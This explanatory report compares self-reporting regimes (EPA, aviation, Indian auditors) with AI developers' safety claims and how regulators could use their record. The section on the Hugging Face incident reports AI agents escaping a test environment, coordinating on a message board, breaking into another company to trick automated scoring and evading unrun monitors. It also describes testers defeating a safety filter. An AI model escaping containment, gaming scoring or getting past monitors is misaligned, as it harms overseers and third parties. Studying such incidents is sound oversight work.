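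The regulator also saves on inspections. If 300 of 1,000 firms break the rules and the regulator inspects a random tenth of the firms that don't report a violation, it makes 100 inspections when none of the 300 reports and 70 when all of them do. Early reports can also limit the damage, for instance after a toxic spill.

The regulator must keep inspecting the firms that report nothing. If it stopped, firms could hide violations without risk, and none would accept a penalty for confessing. Kaplow and Shavell extend this to violations of different severity and conclude that the regulator should inspect firms that report no violation most often, and inspect the others less often the more severe the violation they report. It should not inspect firms that report the most severe violations at all, because they have nothing worse to hide. A regulator that ranks firms by the number of violations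 they report instead inspects the firms that report the most violations most often.

However, those inspections only check whether a report is true. The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out that a violation may predict another the next year. A regulator that keeps a compliance record also cares about next year, which changes the firm's calculation.

Suppose that any violation on a firm's record leads to closer scrutiny that costs the firm another 50, whether the firm reports the violation or an inspector finds it. Reporting now costs 10 + 50 = 60. Hiding costs 0.1 × (100 + 50) = 15, so the firm hides the violation. Reporting would become worthwhile again only if the regulator cut the cost of added scrutiny after a report to 5, a tenth of the cost after a discovery. In general, a violation that the firm reports should add about p times as much scrutiny as one that an inspector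 finds, so the discount for reporting has to be larger when inspections are rarer.

A reported violation may predict future violations just as well as a discovered one does, so a regulator that gives it a tenth of the weight loses some of that information. The regulator could recover part of that by using the report to decide what to look at during an inspection, without inspecting the firm more often.

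Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why firms may still not report their violations. The discount may be too small, which they think is common in practice. A firm may underestimate its chance of getting caught or may not know that it has broken a rule. Or it may know that its violation is unusually hard to find. This last case is the most troublesome, because a discount large enough to persuade the average violator is too small for a firm that is less likely to be caught.

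### EPA's Audit Policy

EPA has used a version of this idea since 1995. It divides a civil penalty into one part for the severity of the violation and another that takes back what the firm saved by not complying. Under its Audit Policy, EPA waives the whole severity part if a firm meets nine conditions, and 75% of it if the firm meets all but the requirement to have found the violation through a systematic search. It also doesn't recommend criminal prosecution of firms that meet the relevant conditions, and it doesn't routinely ask to see their internal audits.

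The firm must report the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it and usually has to correct it within 60. It must find the violation before EPA probably would have, and not through monitoring that the law already requires. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify, and neither do repeat violations. A violation counts as a repeat if a similar one occurred at the same facility within three years, or if it is part of a pattern across the company's facilities within five.

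If confession never carried a penalty, a firm could break the rules every year and confess each time. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the penalty for reporting prevents this. EPA instead excludes repeat violations, which limits how often a firm can use its policy. The policy also gives firms a reason to look for violations they don't know about, which a discount for confession alone might not do.

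EPA may still collect what the firm saved by violating, which can make reporting unattractive. Suppose a violation saved the firm 20, and the full penalty is that 20 plus 80 for severity. With a one in ten chance of detection, hiding the violation costs 10 on average. Reporting costs nothing if EPA waives the full penalty, but 20 if it collects the savings. In the second case, hiding is cheaper unless the chance of detection is at least one in five. Consistent with this, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) found that firms were most likely to disclose violations after inspections or enforcement, although the evidence is mixed.

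According to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, and EPA cited serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times when refusing to reduce a penalty. EPA may have been lenient, or firms may seldom disclose their worst violations because they know these don't qualify. Many disclosures concern paperwork, such as a failure to report toxic emissions, though some involve illegal waste shipments or missing pollution controls.

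A disclosure could mean that a firm has started to police itself properly, or that it wants to look cooperative while hiding something worse. EPA staff disagreed about this. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make her less suspicious of a firm, while another said it would make him more suspicious. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to see disclosures as a "red flag".

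Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested which view was right. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others that had not, for a total of 19,986 facilities. The facilities in each matched group were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. Toffel and Short followed them for up to five years and measured performance by counting abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, for example from ruptured tanks, at the facilities that had to report such releases.

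| Change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities | All facilities | Clean past record | Past violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | −20% | −23% | −7% (not significant) |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | no significant change |

Facilities with clean records had fewer accidents after disclosing, and regulators inspected them less. Those with poor records showed no clear improvement, and regulators inspected them about as often as before. So regulators seem to have rewarded the right firms, even though EPA never promised fewer inspections. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also concludes that disclosing firms improved and that the lighter scrutiny they received was justified.

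The results don't prove that disclosure caused the improvement. A manager who has just decided to take pollution seriously may both disclose old violations and repair the tanks. Even then, disclosure would help a regulator predict the firm's behaviour. A more serious limitation is that the facilities reported their own toxic releases, so a firm that hid accidents would appear to have improved. However, a firm that has just begun internal audits would more likely notice and report more accidents.

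The difference between good and poor records is also less certain than it may look in the table. For toxic releases, it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. And if firms learn that a disclosure brings fewer inspections, some may start to disclose trivial violations to be inspected less.

### Protected reports in aviation

With few exceptions, American aviation does not use certain reports to punish people. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ridge six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots.

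The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, has collected the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing its findings. The FAA does not use the reports to penalize people unless the reports concern accidents or crimes.

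A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days also avoids a fine or licence suspension if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, though the FAA can still record it. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot's record therefore affects the punishment, but reports to NASA don't add to that record.

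This separation protects honest reporters very well, and the reports can still reveal hazards that affect everyone, such as a confusing instruction or a badly marked runway. But they can't show which airline or pilot is most dangerous. They also can't show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. A sudden increase in reports might mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

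Pilots and regulators generally regard the programme as a success, but there is little rigorous evidence. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring its overall effectiveness. A regulator that copied the programme for AI incidents would learn about shared hazards, but would need another source for each developer's record.

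### Who pays the auditor?

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a firm's own reports can require the firm to hire an outside auditor. In Gujarat, the Indian state where extra inspections barely reduced pollution, many plants had to hire private auditors who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and Weil expects the same arrangement to make AI auditors lenient.

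Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year trial of a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants, about half of which, chosen at random, used the new system. It had four parts:

- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
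- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment or carelessness.

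Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from choosing more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. One likely reason is that the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, so accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of punishment.

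The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. With central payment but no rechecks, auditors might have had no reason to lie but also no reason to work carefully, while rechecks without central payment might have left them afraid of losing clients. The trial does show that the whole package works when auditors report a physical quantity that someone else can remeasure. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay AI auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

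### What makes a self-report informative

The bank test works as well as it does because each outcome arrives within a day and the bank makes 250 predictions a year. Over only 25 days, a bank whose losses exceed its predictions three times as often as they should would have no breaches 47% of the time, and an accurate bank would have none 78% of the time, so a supervisor could learn little from a clean record. If a bank instead predicted the annual loss that it should exceed in only one year out of 100, it would need 250 years to produce as many results as the current test uses.

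Where outcomes are rare or slow, the regulator has to rely more on rechecking. The technicians in Gujarat could measure the smoke again themselves instead of waiting for someone to fall ill from it. They didn't need to repeat every reading, because no auditor knew in advance which ones they would repeat. EPA's policy also depends on the possibility of detection, because a firm has little reason to confess to a violation that nobody else could find.

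Even quick outcomes, many observations and regular checks don't guarantee honest reports. Banks had all three and still seem to have understated their risks when capital was short, because the benefit was immediate and the penalty came later. An AI developer racing to release a model may face a similar temptation.

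## How well have AI developers' safety claims held up?

Outsiders have checked too few of AI developers' safety claims for anyone to know how often they fail. Most of the known cases are disputes over whether a company kept a commitment. The most serious failure came in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had said publicly that it monitored models inside the company, but its monitors were not running on that test.

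### Four kinds of failure

A developer whose claim "failed" may have misstated a fact, broken a promise, made a wrong judgement, or changed a promise before it applied. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Kind of failure | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | Birch reports testing the model it released, but it tested an earlier version | Birch's test records |
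| Broken commitment | Birch promises a system card before every release, then publishes one two weeks late | The promise and the dates |
| Judgement that proved wrong | Birch concludes that its model can't escape from a test environment, and the model escapes | Later events or a better test |
| Commitment rewritten before it applied | Birch promises to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous, then drops the promise before any model does | The old and new versions of the promise |

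False statements and wrong judgements both count against a firm's accuracy record, but they should be treated differently. Birch could have looked up which version it tested, but it had to estimate whether the model would escape, and even good estimates sometimes turn out wrong. One wrong judgement is weak evidence about the firm, just as a single loss larger than a bank forecast is weak evidence about the bank. It is stronger evidence if Birch was very confident or ignored warnings.

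Breaking a commitment counts against Birch's compliance record, but rewriting one counts against neither record, because Birch has said nothing false and broken no promise that was in force. Customers who relied on the old promise have still lost something. How much the change should count against Birch depends on why Birch made it, which outsiders usually learn only from Birch.

### Scoring the White House commitments

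In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangers, report the results and protect their model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

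The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The team did not count leaks, press reports, outside analysis or anything published after 2024.

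OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Apple came last with four, or 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 got no points.

A low score doesn't show that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight was about public reporting, so a company could guard its weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that full openness about security could make the weights less secure.

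High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even if a company's other conduct contradicted them.

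The two scorers initially disagreed on 24% of the decisions, partly because the commitments were vague. One commitment asks companies to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a company has done that. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them.

Other scorecards have similar limits because they depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, which makes them better measures of openness than of accuracy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators of what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Researchers have also scored companies against a draft of the EU's AI Act, American guidance on managing AI risks, and recommendations by the British government. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked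 the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments what they had done to meet them, and six replied.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, keeps a public dashboard of cases in which it believes AI companies have weakened or violated their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

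### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with this rating, to prevent the model itself from misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards, which could also violate the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

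OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy. According to OpenAI, substitute tests and its own experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the same documents. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic whom Gallagher cites, reached the same conclusion.

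The framework does leave room for argument about what the safeguards must achieve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the standard that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize the risk" of a misaligned model escaping human control and causing severe harm, and calls it "super vague". OpenAI could argue that a model with little autonomy poses too little risk to need further safeguards, but it would then need good evidence that the model has little autonomy.

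OpenAI's evidence was thin. The company admits in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult hacking tasks even after tens of hours of analysis. This makes OpenAI's conclusion less convincing, though it doesn't settle the question, because the center's own experts took part in the testing.

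The card also supports the Midas Project's point about safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. It admitted that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal review of the risks of internal use.

The facts are mostly clear, and the dispute is about what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and had ten months to clarify the wording before the release, but it explained its narrower reading only in the system card that came with the model. If the critics have read the framework correctly, OpenAI broke a commitment. Even on its own reading, it worded the commitment badly and corrected it when doing so suited the company. California's Attorney General declined to tell Nolan whether his office was investigating.

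### Google, xAI and Anthropic

The case against Google rests on an inference. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and an increase of this size seems to qualify.

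When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations still applied. Google later said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

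If so, Google's first answer was false. But the timing doesn't prove it, since a company can improve a reasoning mode without replacing the model underneath. It is also unclear whether Google broke its commitment to evaluate. Google says it did evaluate the update, and the promise Gallagher quotes is to run evaluations, not to publish them. Someone with access to Google's internal records could probably answer both questions quickly.

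In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in such models, because they often act on their own.

Unless the framework had an exception for coding models, xAI broke this commitment within a week of making it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which at 49% was one percentage point inside the limit. That margin is very small, given that scores on a virology test moved by three or four points when Anthropic changed how it ran the test.

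Anthropic rewrote a commitment rather than breaking it. Its detailed but voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to pause development if the company couldn't meet its own safety standards for a dangerous model. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped that promise. To satisfy California's law, Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. This framework is legally binding but requires little, because according to Gallagher it defines levels of risk without tying them to any binding safeguards.

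Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the change to TIME, saying the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe Anthropic gave in.

Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight. A strict promise can distort a company's judgement of whether the promise's conditions have been met, much as capital rules gave banks a reason to understate their risks. A company that drops such a promise openly may be more trustworthy than one that keeps it by always finding its models safe enough. But Anthropic's promise was valuable mainly because keeping it would have required a large sacrifice, and the company withdrew it before anyone could see whether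 it would make that sacrifice. The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

All three accounts come from a campaign group that wants stricter rules, so the companies' internal records could lead to different conclusions. The xAI case depends least on the group's interpretation, because anyone can compare the score with the limit.

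### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The incident was an unplanned test of OpenAI's public claims about monitoring and containing its models.

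OpenAI had given two assurances about monitoring. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card described a large monitoring system that covered all employees' use of OpenAI's coding agent with standard software. In March 2026, OpenAI said the system had checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, IT Brief UK reported. According to OpenAI, about 1,000 conversations had raised moderate alerts, many during deliberate tests, and none had raised an alert of the highest severity.

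Both assurances may have been true, but they covered employees' coding work. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors did not run on the evaluations in which the agents escaped. Readers of the earlier statements could easily have assumed that OpenAI was watching its most dangerous tests at least as closely as its employees' coding. Checking only whether each statement was true would have missed the problem, and it would have been more useful to ask what the monitoring left out.

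OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it itself and had improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation.

Containment was a judgement that proved wrong. OpenAI had tested the closed environment and considered it sound, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. On its own, this would be a forgivable mistake. However, the company had several warnings:

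- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the agents' message board. They decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- On July 5, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It fixed the problems that it had found and resumed the tests.

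The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

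OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation didn't know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June. It concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. These warnings suggest that OpenAI had trouble passing safety concerns to the people who could act on them, which makes the containment failure more informative about the company than an unlucky escape would be. An evaluator could check whether OpenAI still has that weakness.

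### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited outside investigators to its offices. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days there, according to their opening statement, republished by beSpacific (2026), and took no payment from OpenAI.

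The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. This finding corrected early accounts, including the summary of OpenAI's own report in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which said the agents broke in to steal the test answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, as Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, explains in an essay with the same title as the report.

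But the investigators did not check the assurances about monitoring and containment. Greenblatt lists what their agreement with OpenAI left out, including how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm what it said. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of the facts that bear on its earlier claims.

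LessWrong commenters raised further objections to the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had to rely on other OpenAI models to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, a model's summary made an agent's deception seem more innocent than it was. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

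These are serious limits, but the investigators disclosed them. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and let them come back twice when the first two days were too short. It could have offered much less if it had wanted only good publicity.

OpenAI has since made promises that outsiders could check more easily. It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. For its Astra model, OpenAI describes "universal monitoring" of all uses in which the model acts as an agent, including training and evaluation. An auditor with access to the logs could disprove these claims by finding a single unmonitored test, whereas the earlier assurances left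 it unclear which tests they covered.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI disputes the case.

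Whether OpenAI made a false statement of fact depends on its exact words. If it publicly claimed to monitor all its tests constantly, its own report shows that the claim was false. If it described only its monitoring of employees' coding, the statement may have been accurate but misleading. A court may treat both as deception, but an accuracy record would need to distinguish them.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret because the incidents could vary widely in severity. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days, while another "loss of control" might be an agent that opened a file without permission. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, and that it answered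 subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply. The company says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models, and points to its technical report, the outside investigation and its stronger safeguards. It complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. OpenAI does not address the figure of 80 in the quoted statement.

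OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has disclosed cases in which agents escaped closed environments to cheat on tasks. But this doesn't refute the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its precautions, because companies that have the same kind of accident may have made very different promises.

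The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that one of its security alerts on July 19 led it to the agents, and that it then informed Hugging Face. The difference matters because a company that detects its own failures needs less outside checking than one that learns of them from the victim. If the case goes to trial, messages and alert logs should show which account is correct.

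### How few claims outsiders have checked

Public examples of confirmed claims are harder to find than examples of failed ones, partly because a claim that holds up is rarely news. In one partial confirmation, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its full safeguards on, refused every request to help evade DNA screening. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident also supports some of OpenAI's basic factual claims, such as its claim that an unreleased model did most of the damage. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

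Other outside tests have cast doubt on a developer's judgement. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours trying to get past a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They found six methods that worked on every sample request, or about one per 230 hours. OpenAI concluded that getting past the filter took a lot of effort. But the UK government's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a method that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries for each.

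The two results are not strictly comparable, and the filter was only one of several safeguards. OpenAI also noted that skilled testers succeeded faster. Still, the institute's result suggests that a skilled attacker would not need "a high level of effort". OpenAI published that result in the same card, so readers could judge the claim.

Even these tests covered only a small part of what developers claim, because outsiders typically test a few areas that the developer has agreed to open. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of whether the companies followed them remained limited. Nobody seems to keep a public count of how many claims outsiders have checked and how many held up.

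The Alder and Birch example assumed twenty checked claims for each company, but there is much less public evidence on real developers. With a K of 9, the insurance formula would give a record of three checked claims a credibility weight of only 0.25. The other three quarters of the rating would depend on the industry average, which is unknown.

The few claims that have been checked are also not a random sample. Campaign groups investigate claims that seem doubtful, so the claims they check probably fail more often than claims in general. Evaluators who need a company's permission may find too few failures, since the company can steer them away from its weakest claims. OpenAI, for instance, chose which week the Hugging Face investigators would study, although the agents had begun to misbehave in May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

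### Candid companies look worse

OpenAI itself supplied much of the evidence against it. It admitted in a system card that it lacked good tests for autonomy, and critics used the admission against it. It also published the dates of the warnings it had missed. If California's account is correct, OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 incidents too, which a developer that had never counted its incidents could not have done. Attorney General Rob Bonta then used the figure in his public statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

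Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents, and California accuses the company of withholding much more. But outsiders still know more about OpenAI's failures than about those of companies that have published less. Precise promises also make failures easier to see. xAI's breach was obvious because the company had set a limit of 50%, whereas a vaguer promise to value honesty would have been almost impossible to break.

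Scorecards based on public documents have the opposite bias. OpenAI came first in the White House study because it had published the most evidence, and none of the 30 indicators covered whether a company could contain its own models during tests. A company could therefore rank first on disclosure and last on known incidents, and neither ranking would show how often its claims are true.

METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. OpenAI's figure of 80 could be compared with other developers' figures if they all used the same definition of an incident and searched for incidents equally thoroughly. But a developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude from the California case that it is legally safer not to count incidents.

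## What do AI laws let regulators do with a developer's record?

Under AI laws, how closely regulators check a developer depends mostly on its size, the computing power behind its models, or whether it has signed a code of conduct. No rule in the EU's AI Act, California's law or a bipartisan bill in Congress requires closer checks on a developer because its earlier safety claims were wrong. But each leaves officials some room to consider past conduct and produces documents they could use to compile a record.

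### The EU's enforcement powers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from weapons, hacking or loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate in sequence:

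1. **Information requests.** The office can require any developer to hand over technical documents, summaries of its training data and other evidence that it complies.
2. **Evaluations.** If that information is insufficient, or if an official panel of independent scientists issues an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code.
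3. **Required measures.** If the office finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A developer with a turnover of €5 billion could have to pay up to €150 million.

A history of false claims is not among the grounds for an evaluation, but it could lead to one indirectly. If Birch, the developer with six failed claims, submits documents about a new model, officials could reasonably decide that they are insufficient given its record. Officials can request information from any developer, so they could also send Birch more questions than they send Alder, whose claims all held.

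The office prefers to start with less formal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and describes as a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. If a developer has misled officials before, they have a good reason to stop relying on talks. But the Commission's statement gives no criteria for when talks have failed, so a developer can't tell how much its past answers will count.

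### More trust for signatories

The clearest difference in treatment depends on whether a developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show how it will meet its duties. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust, while other developers can expect more information requests and will have to give more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not.

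This rewards developers for making a promise, whatever their record. Suppose Birch signs the Code and Alder refuses because it objects to one provision. Alder should then expect more questions than Birch, even though all of Alder's checked claims were true.

Officials have some reasons to trust signatories more. They can see from the Code what a signatory has agreed to do, whereas another developer has to explain its own method. Careful developers may also be more willing to sign. But EPA's Performance Track relied on a similar assumption about firms that volunteered, and its members did not clearly perform better than similar facilities outside the programme.

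Christoph describes no rule under which a signatory would lose this trust by breaking the Code. But none of the three powers depends on whether a developer has signed, so the office could send a signatory that ignores its commitments as many requests as it sends Meta. The promise of more trust might make officials reluctant to do so, especially if they want other developers to sign.

Christoph suggests that the office ask all signatories early on to demonstrate how they are meeting their commitments. Officials could then compare signatories and later check whether their statements were true. The Act also lets a developer under scrutiny replace a vague promise with checkable commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the matter. If the developer later breaks them, the violation should be much easier to establish than a failure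 to follow the spirit of the Code.

Officials will also need evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The AI Office now has an online tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company that builds on Birch's model might notice that a safeguard described in the system card doesn't work.

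The office has few people to follow up such leads. Christoph describes the unit for the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small staff strengthens the case for choosing targets carefully, but official findings will also build up slowly. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months and later ones against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these led to a fine in the first year.

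### What California's law puts on record

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as weapons or loss of control.

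The choice of thresholds was controversial. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes the advice of an expert group that Newsom convened. The group warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, could miss important companies, and thought that training compute might be the most attractive option. California used both compute and revenue. The group's warning is compatible with using a track record to decide how closely officials check the companies that the law already covers.

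SB 53 doesn't tell officials to use a record in this way, but several of its duties produce evidence for one:

| Duty | What it adds to a developer's record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Promises that outsiders can compare with the developer's conduct | A required standard for the promises |
| Publish any change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification | The date of each version and the stated reason for the change | A bar on weakening the framework |
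| Publish the results of catastrophic risk assessments with each new model | Claims that outsiders could check | A duty on anyone to check them |
| Send the state regular assessments of risks from internal use | Forecasts that officials can compare with later events | Independent confirmation |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Some of the most serious failures | Most near misses |

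The rule on changes solves a problem with voluntary frameworks by letting evaluators find out which promise was in force when a developer released a model. A developer can still drop a promise before it becomes inconvenient, but must announce the change publicly and give a reason.

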